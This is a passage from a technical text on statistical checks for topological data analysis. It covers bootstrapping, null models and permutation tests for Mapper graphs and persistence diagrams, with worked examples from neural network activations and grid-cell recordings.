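Each of the n draws in a bootstrap sample misses a given point with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as n grows. The sample therefore contains only about 63% of the distinct points, and the remaining draws are copies. On a curve, this makes the average gap between neighbouring distinct points about 58% longer.

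Repeated points in a bootstrap sample add nothing to a Vietoris-Rips diagram, so the bootstrap compares the full cloud with a thinned version of itself. Thinning may leave a large loop in a dense cloud almost unchanged, but it changes counts of small features. For example, at a scale close to zero, 1,000 distinct points form 1,000 components, as would any new sample of that size. Bootstrap samples average 632 components, with a standard deviation of about 10. The middle 95% of the bootstrap results run from about 613 to 652 and so exclude 1,000.

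A persistent Betti number is the number of features born by one scale and still alive at a later one. *Bootstrapping Persistent Betti Numbers and Other Stabilizing Statistics* (Roycraft, Krebs and Polonik, 2020) shows that the standard bootstrap can fail to give valid confidence intervals for these numbers, and proves that a smoothed bootstrap works. The smoothed bootstrap draws new points from a smoothed estimate of the distribution, so it produces no exact copies of points.

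Their theorem has limited use for judging a single prominent loop, because it describes the many small features of a large cloud, at scales that shrink at the same rate as the spacing between points as the sample grows. The smoothed bootstrap also requires an estimate of the distribution, which is hard to get in hundreds of dimensions.

### Bootstrapping a Mapper graph

To bootstrap a Mapper graph, the analyst rebuilds it from each resample and compares the new graphs with the original. According to Sen and colleagues, there is no generally accepted measure for comparing Mapper graphs, so the analyst should choose one that fits the claim being made about the graph. Carrière and colleagues, for example, construct confidence regions by comparing the lens values at which branches and loops begin and end.

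Checking a claim about the number of loops requires computing the cycle rank and the number of components in every resample. These numbers can agree even when the graphs differ. Suppose a false loop can form at either of two places in a graph with no other loops, and each resample contains exactly one of the two. The cycle rank is then always 1, even if each loop appears in only about half of the resamples. Checking a claim about a particular branch or loop therefore requires comparing the points it contains across resamples.

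#### Recomputing the lens and the cover

The bootstrap should recompute any lens that came from the data, such as a principal component, because a new sample would give a slightly different one. A lens fixed in advance, such as the norm, stays the same. The bootstrap should also recompute a clustering distance set from the spacing of the points and repeat any search used to choose settings. If the analyst keeps these at their original values, the bootstrap measures only how the graph varies given those choices.

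Software often sets the ends of the range covered by the intervals at the smallest and largest lens values, so a single point can change the graph. Suppose the lens values run from 10 to 30, apart from one point at 40, and the analyst asks for 20 intervals. Ignoring overlap, each interval has length 1.5, and about 13 of them cover the main part of the data. Roughly 37% of bootstrap samples omit the point at 40. In those samples, each interval has length 1 and all 20 cover the main part. The cycle rank may therefore jump between two typical values across bootstrap samples. If it does, setting the ends at chosen percentiles of the lens makes the graph steadier, and the bootstrap should recompute those percentiles for each sample.

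Thinning also affects Mapper. Removing any one of the twelve clock points breaks the ring, and only about one bootstrap sample in 18,600 contains all twelve. The effect is weaker with larger datasets, but if the clustering distance is just large enough to connect the full cloud, the cloud will still fall into pieces when a third of the points are missing. DBSCAN adds a second distortion because repeated copies of a point count towards its minimum number of neighbours. If the original cycle rank or number of components lies outside the range of the bootstrap values, thinning is a likely cause, and the spread of those values is a poor guide to sampling variation.

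#### Matching nodes between graphs

Nodes have no fixed identity across resamples, so the analyst must match them by the points they contain. If the lens and cover stay fixed, the graphs share the same intervals, and the analyst can pair up the clusters within each interval, as in the instability measure of Belchí and colleagues.

When the cover changes, a cluster may have no counterpart, so it is easier to compare pairs of points. For each pair, the analyst takes the resamples that contain both points and calculates the share in which they fall in the same node. Any two points appear together in about 40% of bootstrap samples, so 1,000 resamples give about 400 comparisons per pair. A cloud of 300,000 points has too many pairs to track, but a random selection of pairs is enough.

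An analyst can test a branch in the same way, by listing the points on the original branch and checking whether each new graph has a branch that contains most of the listed points still present in the resample and few other points. The share of resamples that pass measures support for the branch. This share depends on the cut-offs for "most" and "few", so the analyst has to set them before looking at the results. A branch caused by the clustering rule could appear in every resample, so the share is not the probability that the branch is real.

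### Fifty resamples of the Swiss roll

Sen and colleagues drew 50 bootstrap samples from the Swiss roll with a hole. Across these samples, the standard deviation of the cycle rank was 8.8% of its mean for Ball Mapper, 14.9% for conventional Mapper and 37.1% for F-mapper. Fifty samples are enough to support this ranking. If the cycle ranks are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 50 values has an error of about 10%, or about 0.9 percentage points for Ball Mapper and 1.5 for conventional Mapper. Fifty samples would be too few to estimate a 95% confidence limit, because only two or three values would lie beyond it.

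The order does not show which method is most reliable, because dividing by the mean gives lower percentages to methods that count more loops. F-mapper's mean was 3.6 loops, so its standard deviation was about 1.3. Ball Mapper had the lowest percentage but the largest standard deviation, between 30 and 42 loops if its mean lay within the range of its counts in the separate noise test (339 to 482).

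Resampling also could not reveal that Ball Mapper's loop count was far too high. In every resample, the method covers the same sheet with balls of the same size and produces a similar mesh of overlapping balls, so the false loops reappear.

### Resampling the independent units

All these procedures assume that the points are independent draws. If an activation cloud contains several tokens per prompt, the independent unit is the prompt, so the analyst should draw whole prompts with replacement and include all the tokens of each prompt drawn.

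Whether the analyst resamples tokens or prompts can decide whether a loop looks stable. Suppose a point cloud has 100 prompts of 50 tokens each, and all the points of one loop come from a single prompt. If the analyst resamples the 5,000 tokens, a resample has about a 10^-22 chance of containing none of that prompt's tokens. The loop will lose some points but may appear in nearly every resample. If the analyst resamples prompts, about 37% of the resamples omit that prompt and the loop with it.

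Subsampling tokens also makes the confidence band too narrow. When a subsample leaves out a token, it usually keeps others from the same prompt, and one of them may be close to the missing token. Tokens from a new prompt would have no such neighbours in the cloud. Subsampling whole prompts gives a more realistic distance, though the theorem of Fasy and colleagues does not cover clouds whose points come in groups.

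The right unit to resample depends on the claim. For a claim about how one trained network represents new inputs, the units are inputs. A claim about networks of a certain design requires several training runs, each with its own random seed, because testing one network on more inputs doesn't measure how another would differ. If an analyst generated the prompts from 20 templates and wants to draw conclusions about other wordings, the units are the templates.

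Some analyses use a fixed set of items rather than a random sample. The seven weekday averages of Gupta and colleagues are an example, since another study of weekdays would use the same seven days. More than 99% of bootstrap samples of the days would omit at least one day and open a gap in the ring. Resampling the prompts behind each average keeps all seven days and measures the variation that a new study would have.

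When each unit supplies enough points for its own diagram, the analyst can treat the diagrams as the data. Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2014) prove in *On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* that the bootstrap works for the average landscape of independent diagrams. The analyst computes one landscape per unit, repeatedly resamples the landscapes with replacement, and records the largest difference between each new average curve and the original one. The value that 5% of these differences exceed is the half-width of a 95% band. The band describes the average landscape across units, which may look quite different from the landscape of all the points combined. The method also needs a reasonable number of units, since five training runs allow only 126 different bootstrap samples, too few for a trustworthy 95% band.

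#### How false replication shrinks p-values

Treating dependent measurements as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is. For an average over tokens, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of tokens, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two tokens of the same prompt. With 1,000 prompts of 300 tokens and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 tokens are worth about 9,700 independent ones. The usual standard error is then too small by a factor of 5.6. A difference of one true standard error, which has a p-value of 0.32, would appear to be 5.6 standard errors, with a p-value of about 3 in 100 million. The formula does not apply exactly to topological summaries, but the direction of the error is the same.

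Overlapping subsamples cause the same problem. Suppose an analyst has one cloud from each of two networks, draws 100 random halves from each, computes a summary such as total lifetime for every half, and compares the two sets of 100 numbers with a t-test. If the summary behaves like an average, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Call the standard error of the summary for a full cloud s. Even if the networks do not differ, chance makes the two clouds differ by about 1.4s.
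2. Random halves of one cloud vary around that cloud's value with a standard deviation of about s.
3. The t-test treats the 100 halves as independent and concludes that it knows each cloud's value to within s/10. The standard error of the difference is then 0.14s.
4. A chance difference of 1.4s therefore gives a t-value of about 10.

The test would give a significant result in about 84% of comparisons between identical networks, instead of 5%. With 1,000 halves per cloud, the figure rises to 95%, because drawing more subsamples lowers the p-value without adding data. Researchers have also measured this inflation in practice.

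Subsamples can show how much a summary varies within one cloud, but the comparison between the networks still uses only one cloud from each. To test whether two training methods differ, the analyst could train ten networks with each method, compute one summary per network, and compare the two sets of ten numbers. Readers can also judge the evidence more easily when results are reported per network or per person. Park and colleagues tested 280 stretches of breathing data from 40 people. They found a significant loop in 142 of the stretches, and 35 of the people had at least one such stretch. Stretches from the same person resemble one another, so the sample size for a claim about people is 40.

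## Testing features against null models and permutations

A branch or loop that appears in every bootstrap sample may still be an artifact, so the analyst also needs to test it against a null model:

1. Choose a number that measures the feature, such as the longest loop lifetime or the cycle rank. This is the test statistic.
2. Compute it for the real data.
3. Generate N datasets of the same size from the null model and repeat the whole analysis on each, including any centring, projection, lens and clustering.
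4. Count the null datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (1 + N).

Adding the 1s counts the real dataset as one more draw from the null model, so p is never 0. With 19 null datasets the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 999 it is 0.001. An analyst who tests 1,000 loops and divides the 5% threshold by 1,000 therefore needs at least 19,999 null datasets.

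A small p-value is evidence against the null model used, but not for any particular alternative. If the coordinates are uncorrelated in the null data but correlated in the real data, correlation alone may explain the small p-value.

### What each null model preserves

| Null model | Preserves | Removes | A rejection may only mean that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise with equal variances | number of points, overall spread | correlations and everything else | the cloud is not round |
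| Covariance-matched Gaussian | variances and correlations | clusters, loops, long tails, skewness | the cloud is not Gaussian |
| Columns shuffled independently | each neuron's set of values | all relations between neurons | some neurons are related |
| Shuffled labels | the cloud and the group sizes | the link between labels and positions | the labels depend on position |
| Untrained network, same inputs | inputs and architecture | whatever training changed | training changed the activations |

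In a column shuffle, the analyst arranges the activations with one column per neuron and shuffles each column independently. This preserves each neuron's long tails and zeros, which a Gaussian null loses, but it removes the correlations between neurons, so almost any real layer will differ from its shuffled version. Suppose 100 neurons have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The participation ratio, which measures how many directions the variance occupies, is then about 4, and the standard deviation of squared distances between points is about 72% of their mean. Shuffling raises the ratio to about 100 and lowers the relative standard deviation to about 14%. Many persistence statistics will detect this difference even if the real cloud is a single Gaussian.

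Shuffling columns can also create structure. If two tight clusters lie at (1, 1) and (-1, -1), shuffling the two coordinates separately gives four clusters at the corners of a square. The shuffled data have a loop that the original data lack, and it persists from a scale of about 2 to 2.83.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps to separate what the trained network learned from what was already in its inputs. If dog photographs also form a cluster in a network with random weights, training is not needed to explain the cluster. The analyst should repeat the comparison with several random initialisations. It should use death-to-birth ratios instead of lifetimes, because training usually changes the length of the activation vectors.

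A trained network could differ from an untrained one because of training in general, rather than because it learned the task. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) controls for this by comparing networks trained on clothing images with the correct labels to networks trained on the same images with randomly reassigned labels. The networks with random labels fitted 67.9% of their assigned labels but scored 10.3% on the real task, about chance for ten classes. The study examined weights, but the same control would work for activations.

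### How a single cloud produces different groups

Only one study in Topaz's audit used a null model, and it compared its graphs with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. Topaz shows why this comparison is too easy to pass.

Take a single Gaussian cloud with ten features, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The first principal component gives each feature the same weight, 0.316, and has variance 5.5. For Gaussian data, the points at position c along this component have an average value of

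(weight of the feature) × c

for each feature. If we cut the cloud at 0, the average position is 1.87 in the upper half and -1.87 in the lower. Every feature therefore averages 0.59 in one half and -0.59 in the other. The halves differ by 1.18 standard deviations in every feature, although the cloud has no subgroups. With uncorrelated features, the same cut would give a difference of only 0.50.

Topaz's first theorem covers any division of the first component into intervals. It splits the features into two blocks and shows that the largest difference between intervals, in the average of either block, is at least

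(average weight of the block) × (distance between the average positions in the two end intervals),

taking whichever block has the larger average weight in absolute value. This is above zero unless the weights cancel out in both blocks, which almost never happens. The theorem does not cover real Mapper graphs, whose groups also depend on clustering. Topaz argues that these groups roughly follow the order of the lens, and uses simulations to test the full procedure.

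The test statistic, which Topaz calls dissociation, measures the same kind of difference in a Mapper graph:

1. Divide the graph into communities, which are groups of densely connected nodes, with a standard method called the Louvain algorithm.
2. Assign each data point to the community that contains most of its nodes.
3. Split the features into two fixed halves. For each community, average the values over its points and over the features in each half.
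4. Take the largest difference between any two communities in either half.

The null datasets come from a Gaussian with the covariance of the real data.

### Why shuffling community labels always rejects

A simpler test would keep the data and the community sizes, randomly reassign points to communities, and recompute the dissociation. Topaz's second theorem shows that this shuffled dissociation shrinks towards zero like 1/√n if the number of communities stays fixed and each keeps a fixed share of the n points. This happens because each shuffled community is a random sample of the whole point cloud, so its averages approach the overall averages.

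With 1,000 points from the ten-feature cloud, randomly reassigning points to two halves gives differences with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The observed difference of 1.18 is about 24 times as large, so the test decisively rejects the null hypothesis even though there are no subgroups. Collecting more data makes this false result look even stronger, because Mapper formed the communities from the points' positions and the observed difference therefore does not shrink.

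Shuffling labels is valid when the labels come from outside the analysis. For example, an analyst who knows in advance which prompts are questions and which are statements can shuffle those labels to test whether the two kinds differ in their activations.

### The covariance-matched test in simulations

Topaz simulated 200 datasets of 300 points for each of several data types and compared each dataset with 50 null datasets. The test rejected the null model when the dissociation was more than 1.645 standard deviations above the null average, which should happen in about 5% of datasets that fit that model.

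| Simulated data | Rejections |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian cloud, 10 to 500 features | 4.0% to 6.0% |
| One cloud with long tails | 79.5% |
| One skewed cloud | 23.0% |
| Two groups that differ in every feature | 0% to 3.0% |
| Two groups that differ in 5 of 50 features | 3.5% and 6.5% |
| Two groups with equal averages but different correlations | 2.5% to 11.0% |

The test has the right error rate for Gaussian data but often rejects the null model for single clouds of other shapes. It almost never detects real subgroups, because the distance between two groups adds to the covariance, which the null model reproduces.

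For example, suppose half the points lie near -1 along some direction and half near 1, so the variance in that direction is about 1. In a Gaussian with variance 1, the top and bottom tenths average about 1.75 and -1.75. If Mapper puts those tenths in separate communities, the difference between them is about 3.5 in the null data, compared with about 2 in the real data. The test therefore becomes less likely to reject as the two groups move apart.

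### Four published Mapper analyses

Topaz applied both tests to rough replications of four published analyses. In the table, a z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the dissociation exceeds the null average.

| Data | Points and features | z-score, shuffled labels | p-value, covariance-matched null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer genes, one lens | 336 × 1,500 | 4.40 | 0.24 |
| Breast cancer genes, two lenses | 336 × 1,500 | 5.91 | 0.10 |
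| Votes in the US House | 438 × 688 | 22.36 | 0.95 |
| Basketball players | 452 × 7 | 3.30 | below 0.005 |
| Basketball players, without single-player communities | 452 × 7 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
| Brain tumour genes | 534 × 4,500 | 6.08 | below 0.01 |
| Brain tumour genes, without a single-sample community | 534 × 4,500 | not recomputed | 0.20 |

Of the 40 communities in the basketball graph, 26 contained one player each. A single player with extreme statistics can determine the largest difference, and leaving out these communities reduced the dissociation from 5.34 to 1.80. Across all 20 combinations of resolution and overlap that Topaz tried, the test always rejected the null hypothesis with the single-player communities included and never did without them. Topaz excluded them after seeing the results and presents this as a sensitivity analysis. In the breast cancer data, one of 12 settings gave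 a z-score of 3.34, so that conclusion depends partly on the settings.

Failing to reject the null model is not evidence that subgroups are absent. In the voting data, the p-value was 0.95 even though the communities matched a small group of moderates and the two parties, which certainly exist. The brain tumours also have well-established molecular subtypes. Topaz's results show only that these graphs, measured in this way, add no evidence of subgroups beyond the covariance.

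### Using the Gaussian null on activations

Activations are rarely Gaussian. A ReLU layer outputs no negative numbers and often many zeros, and activation norms in InceptionV1 have long tails. Long tails alone caused rejections of the Gaussian null in 79.5% of Topaz's simulations, so a rejection on activations may reflect long tails rather than subgroups. An analyst can add a second null model with the same covariance but longer tails, such as a multivariate t-distribution, and check whether the feature also exceeds what that model produces. The Gaussian null also draws every point independently, so dependence among tokens from the same prompt can cause a rejection by itself.

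Dissociation compares averages, so it cannot support a claim about a loop. A ring and a filled disc with the same covariance both have communities on opposite sides with different averages. According to Topaz, other statistics can replace dissociation in the same procedure. For a loop, the largest death-to-birth ratio in H1 is a natural choice. This ratio is about 35 for 1,000 random points on a circle. A Gaussian cloud would almost never match it, because a ratio that large requires more than 100 points spaced around an empty circle.

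When a layer has more neurons than the sample has vectors, the sample covariance matrix is singular, because n points vary in at most n − 1 directions, and the usual method of drawing Gaussian samples fails. Topaz either draws null points only in the directions where the data vary or uses ridge regularisation, which adds a small variance in every direction. Topaz argues that the ridge made the null easier to exceed in the tumour analysis, but the added variance, about a millionth per direction, was too small to matter.

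Neither remedy makes the null resemble the data when neurons greatly outnumber vectors. Suppose the data are 1,000 vectors of 4,000 numbers, all independent Gaussian noise. The squared distances between the vectors have a standard deviation of about 2.2% of their mean. The covariance estimated from these vectors concentrates the variance in fewer directions, with a participation ratio of about 800, so the corresponding figure for the null clouds is about 5%. A persistence statistic could therefore separate the real data from the null even though the real data are Gaussian.

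Topaz confirmed the error rate only up to about 1.7 features per point, while the breast cancer and tumour datasets have 4.5 and 8.4 respectively. Activations are usually easy to collect, so the simplest solution is to run more independent inputs through the network until they far outnumber the neurons. Topaz also suggests shrinkage estimators, which pull the estimated covariance towards a simpler one.

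### A p-value for a single loop

Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, proposed a test that requires no simulated data. It compares each loop with the other loops in the same persistence diagram:

1. Compute the death-to-birth ratio r of every loop.
2. Transform it to ℓ = A log(log r) + B. A is 1 for Vietoris-Rips complexes and 1/2 for Čech complexes. B is the constant that makes the average ℓ in the diagram equal to -0.577.
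3. Compute p = exp(−exp(ℓ)), the probability that a value from the left-skewed Gumbel distribution is at least as large as ℓ.
4. Call a loop significant if p is below 0.05 divided by the number of loops. This is the Bonferroni correction for testing many loops at once.

For Vietoris-Rips complexes, the formula simplifies to

p = exp(−0.561 × log r / G),

where G is the geometric mean of log r over all loops. In a diagram with 1,000 loops, a loop is significant if its log r exceeds 17.6 × G. If G is 0.05, the required ratio is about 2.4, and if G is 0.1, it is about 5.8. The threshold thus adapts to the noise in the diagram, unlike a fixed cut-off such as 1.25.

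The test can reject long-lived loops that form by bridging a gap. Bobrowski and Skraba drew 1,000 points from a flat ring with a strip cut out, which has no closed loop. When the cut was very narrow, the test often reported a loop, because the sample looked like one from a complete ring. Once the cut was at least about 0.15 times the ring's outer radius, the test rejected the false loop every time. The loop still had a long lifetime, but its late birth reduced the ratio.

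### What mathematicians have proved about the ratios

Bobrowski and Skraba found the transformation partly by chance and conjectured its properties. They proposed that, for a given dimension, type of complex and type of hole, noise ratios have the same distribution whatever distribution the points come from. They also proposed that the transformed values follow one distribution across all dimensions, complexes and types of hole, and that this is the Gumbel distribution.

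Their evidence came mainly from samples of 10,000 to a million points in two to five dimensions. Image patches and a speech recording also fitted the formula. They found two exceptions, a slightly perturbed grid and a random process in which points repel one another. Both space the points evenly, which prevents the dense clusters that produce large ratios. Farthest-point sampling also spaces points evenly, so the formula may not fit a diagram computed from a subsample chosen this way.

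According to Bobrowski and Škraba, later work proved that the distribution of ratios converges to a universal limit. Their theorem of September 2026 concerns only the largest noise ratio. For loops in the Čech complex of about n random points in d dimensions, it states that this ratio approaches

log n / (3.14 × (d − 1) × log log n)

as n grows while d stays fixed. The theorem does not establish the Gumbel formula that gives the p-values.

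The theorem conflicts with that formula for extreme loops. If the transformed values behaved like independent Gumbel draws, the largest Čech ratio among m loops would grow faster than any power of m, but the theorem limits its growth to slightly slower than log n. So the Gumbel distribution can describe most loops but not the most extreme ones, which are the ones that matter in a significance test. In large, low-dimensional samples, the formula should overstate how often noise produces very large ratios, making the test cautious.

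Nobody has shown that this holds for a few hundred points in thousands of dimensions. For 300 points in 1,000 dimensions, the limit formula gives a largest ratio of 0.001, which is impossible because the ratio can't be below 1. The formula reaches 1 only when the number of points has about 14,000 digits. In such a cloud of 300 points, distance concentration determines the ratios. A persistence diagram with few points also gives a less accurate estimate of B, and one real loop can shift that estimate noticeably.

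An analyst can check the test by applying it to Gaussian clouds with the same covariance and number of points as the activations. If the test reports a significant loop in more than 5% of these clouds, the analyst should instead compare the largest ratio in the activations with the largest ratio in each simulated cloud.

### Comparing two groups of diagrams

When each independent unit has its own persistence diagram, a permutation test can compare two groups without a model of how the data arise. With ten networks per training method and one diagram per network, the test works as follows:

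1. Compute a statistic that is large when the groups differ, such as the distance between their average persistence landscapes.
2. Randomly reassign the 20 diagrams to two groups of ten and recompute the statistic. Repeat this N times.
3. Count the reassignments that give a statistic at least as large as the original and compute p = (1 + count) / (1 + N).

*A Two-Sample Test on Weighted Persistence Intensity Functions in Topological Data Analysis* (Han, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists earlier tests of this kind. Bubenik based one on persistence landscapes, and Robinson and Turner based one on distances between diagrams.

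The permutation test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, all the diagrams come from the same distribution. Researchers often want to test something narrower, such as whether two groups have the same expected number of loops at each scale. Han and colleagues note that the permutation test may then be invalid, because groups with the same expected counts can differ in variability.

For example, suppose each of five networks has either 0 or 20 loops with equal probability, and each of 50 other networks has exactly 10. Both groups have an expected count of 10, but a permutation test on the difference in average counts rejects whenever at least four of the five networks have the same count. This happens 37.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Equal group sizes reduce this problem.

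Han and colleagues instead divide the observed difference by an estimate of its variability, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. They prove that the test's error rate approaches the correct level as the number of diagrams grows, but this guarantee may not apply with only five or ten training runs per group.

*Topologically Invariant Permutation Test* (Dakurah, 2025) presents a test for weighted graphs, such as maps of correlated activity between brain regions. The analysis starts with every pair of regions connected and deletes edges from weakest to strongest. Each deletion either splits off a component, which is a birth, or breaks a loop, which is a death. A graph of 100 regions always has 99 births and 4,851 deaths, so two such graphs are easy to compare.

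Dakurah shuffles the sets of births and the sets of deaths between the groups separately. This assumes births and deaths can vary independently. If some brains have stronger connections overall, both their births and their deaths will occur later, and separate shuffling removes that correlation. A statistic that adds the group differences in births and deaths would then vary too little under the null, which could produce false positives. Shuffling each person's births and deaths together avoids this.

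### Why five seeds cannot give p < 0.05

The number of networks compared limits how small a permutation p-value can be. With three networks in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign them to the two groups. Swapping the groups leaves a two-sided statistic unchanged, so at least two assignments match the most extreme result, and p cannot be below 2/20, or 0.1.

In a paired design, each seed supplies one network per condition, and the analyst computes the difference between the two. If the conditions are equivalent, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. A sign-flip test recomputes the average difference for every combination of signs and counts how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

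| Design | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |
| 9 pairs | 512 | 0.0039 |

Drawing more random arrangements does not lower these limits. With five pairs, about one in 16 random sign patterns is as extreme as the strongest possible result, so p stays near 0.0625 even with a million draws.

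Gogulapati trained networks with five paired seeds and treated each neuron's incoming weights as a point. In the third hidden layer, the total H1 lifetime, averaged over training, was 1.62 higher with correct labels than with fixed random labels. The difference was positive for all five seeds, and its average was 6.5 times the standard deviation across seeds. The sign-flip test still gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs.

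The study made seven comparisons and applied the Holm correction. This correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 7, the next by 6, and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. The smallest corrected p-value was therefore 7 × 0.0625 = 0.4375. No result could have been significant, so 0.4375 is not evidence that the labels had no effect. Nine seeds would have been enough for one comparison to be significant at the 5% level after this correction.

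A paired t-test on the same differences would give a p-value of about 0.0001, or about 0.001 after multiplying by 7. The test assumes the differences are normally distributed, which five values cannot confirm. Gogulapati describes the differences without claiming they are significant, and reports that adding topology to ordinary measurements did not improve early prediction of which labels a network was training on.

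### The torus in grid cells

A study of rat brains shows how a null model can support a topological claim, and the limits of that support. Grid cells are neurons, grouped into modules, that fire when an animal is at any of several places arranged in a hexagonal pattern across its surroundings. Because this pattern repeats in two directions, models in which connections between the cells produce the pattern predict that a module's joint activity lies on a torus.

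Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this prediction in six modules from three rats, with 65 to 149 cells per module. They represented each moment of a recording as a vector of the cells' firing rates, reduced the vectors to six principal components, and computed persistence diagrams. The diagrams for a torus should show one long-lived component, two long-lived loops and one long-lived cavity.

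The null model used 1,000 random rotations of the spike times, in which spikes shifted past the end of a recording reappeared at the beginning. In all six modules, the four expected features lasted longer than any in the shuffled data, which gives p = 1/1,001. This kind of shuffle test also accounts for loops created by the projection, provided that every shuffled recording goes through the same projection.

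Rotation preserves each cell's firing rate and rhythm but removes the coordination between cells, so coordinated activity on a ring or a sphere could also exceed this null. The evidence for a torus comes from the full set of long-lived features, which the models had predicted, and from further tests. Most cells fired at a single location on the torus, and these locations stayed similar when the rats moved to a different track, shifting by an average of 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees after shuffling. The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the rats were not moving through space.

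An analyst could apply the same null to a language model by circularly shifting each neuron's activations along a text by a different random amount. This would preserve how each neuron's values change from token to token, which ordinary column shuffling destroys. But any coordination between neurons could lead the test to reject the null.

di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, reanalysed the recordings with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a diagram resembles that of a torus. They compared each diagram with an idealised version that kept the two longest loops and the longest cavity and shortened everything else. Although all six modules had passed the shuffle test, the score for the cavity ranged from 0.34 to 0.86 across recordings. In the weakest module, the diagram probably had more than two long-lived loops.

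Di Sarra and colleagues also shifted individual spikes by small random amounts. Shifts of around 100 milliseconds had little effect. Larger shifts, of up to about 500 milliseconds, destroyed the torus but barely changed the cells' hexagonal firing patterns. These times match the periods of rhythms in the brain, so they simulated cells with hexagonal firing patterns, with and without such rhythms. The simulated activity resembled a torus about as closely as the real data did when the rhythms were included, and much less closely when they were not. The simulated cells had no connections to one another, so a torus that passes the shuffle test is not by itself evidence that connections between the cells produce it.

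## Checking published claims about network activations

The grid-cell researchers had a predicted shape before they computed any diagram. Researchers who study artificial networks have more often drawn a graph first and then looked for structure in it, so their claims need checks that the original analysis may not have included.

### TopoAct's forks and loops

Rathore and colleagues built *TopoAct* for exploration, and later studies adopted its norm lens. Rathore's team made six graphs for each of nine InceptionV1 layers, 54 in total. Every graph used 70 intervals. The six settings combined three overlaps (20%, 30% and 50%) with two rules for the DBSCAN distance, either 1,000 for every layer or a value fitted to each layer.

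Forks in these graphs have been interpreted as places where the network separates kinds of input, and some loops as different aspects of one kind. The fork between animal legs and human faces starts at a node of 381 activation vectors, about 0.13% of the total. One loop links six nodes of mostly bird images, some showing heads and others bodies and legs.

The settings differ between examples. In layer 5a, a fork between birds and mammals appears in a graph with a clustering distance of 1,000, while the bird loop appears in a graph with a distance of 790. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, a fork between horses and deer appears with 40 intervals and 20% overlap, and a fork between frogs and cats appears with 100 intervals and 40% overlap. Rathore and colleagues do not report whether either ResNet-18 fork appears under the other's settings.

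Both InceptionV1 loops reported by Rathore and colleagues have six nodes. With one lens and an overlap of 30%, a six-node loop covers at most four neighbouring intervals. That is too few for the convergence theorem to guarantee that the loop is real. Rathore and colleagues also concluded that the theorem's assumptions do not apply to their data.

The leg-face fork was checked in two ways to see whether it was spurious. Principal component analysis of the points on its two branches showed that the branches pointed in different directions, and a comparison with about 86,000 neighbours showed that the fork's points formed separate clusters. However, both checks use points that the graph had already selected. If we keep only the points of a flat, round Gaussian cloud that lie within 15 degrees of either of two perpendicular directions, a plot of them also shows two arms, although the cloud has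 no branches.

Drawing a new sample would have been a better check. They used 300 of the roughly 1,000 training images per class, so they could easily have drawn two more samples of that size without reusing an image. They also ran no null model. For the language model BERT, they used all 81,857 tokens of 4,780 sentences, so a branch in its graph may depend on a few texts.

Rathore and colleagues warn that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want. The forks in their graphs are best treated as hypotheses, and some are quite specific. For example, one BERT graph separates uses of "after" from uses of "when", which a linguist could test on new sentences.

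### Class separation in ResNet-18

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine and colleagues extended this work to a ResNet-18 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They used the norm lens, 40 intervals, 25% overlap and DBSCAN with a minimum of five points. They tuned these settings by hand but fitted the clustering distance separately to each layer and type of sample.

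The paper's main claim is that the graph separates the classes more clearly in deeper layers. To test whether this depends on which vectors are sampled, the paper compares graphs built from one random position per image with graphs built from every position. Both show similar forks at layer 16. But the random positions are a subset of the full set, drawn from the same images and network, so the agreement is little evidence that the result would hold for new images.

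Adding noise to the images at a level of 0.1 barely changed the graph, but the classes became harder to distinguish as the noise increased. Graphs from four networks trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, also had branches that matched classes. These checks make it unlikely that the separation is peculiar to one network or dataset.

The layer at which separation begins is less certain. Forks were already visible at layer 15 when positions were chosen from the foreground of each image, but they were less clear when positions were chosen at random. The clustering distance at that layer also differed, at 8.50 for foreground positions and 4.22 for random ones, so the clearer forks could be due to the sampling, the clustering distance, or both.

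Purvine and colleagues measured separation by node purity, defined as 1 divided by the number of classes in a node. A node with 999 dog images and one cat image therefore has a purity of only 0.5. Purity also depends on node size. If labels were random and the ten classes equally common, nodes of five points would have an average purity of 0.25, and nodes of several hundred points would have a purity of 0.10. A layer that breaks into smaller nodes can therefore score higher without separating the classes any better.

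Shuffling the class labels across images while keeping the graph fixed would give the purity expected by chance at each layer. The shuffle is valid here because neither the lens nor the clustering used the labels. The analysis should also use test images, since a network usually separates the images it was trained on more cleanly than new ones.

The persistence diagrams were much better replicated than the Mapper graphs, each of which came from a single trained network. Purvine and colleagues trained 100 networks with different seeds and computed diagrams from 1,000 test images, taking the activation vector at the position with the largest norm in each image. The pattern of distances between layers was very similar across networks, with a correlation of about 0.91.

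The paper concludes that the topological structures do not depend on the training run. The pattern might instead reflect the typical length of the vectors in each layer, because the distance used to compare the diagrams grows with their scale. Repeating the comparison with rescaled point clouds and with untrained networks would test this. The result also doesn't confirm the forks, because similar distances between diagrams don't show that the same classes lie on the same branches.

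### How pure would small components be by chance?

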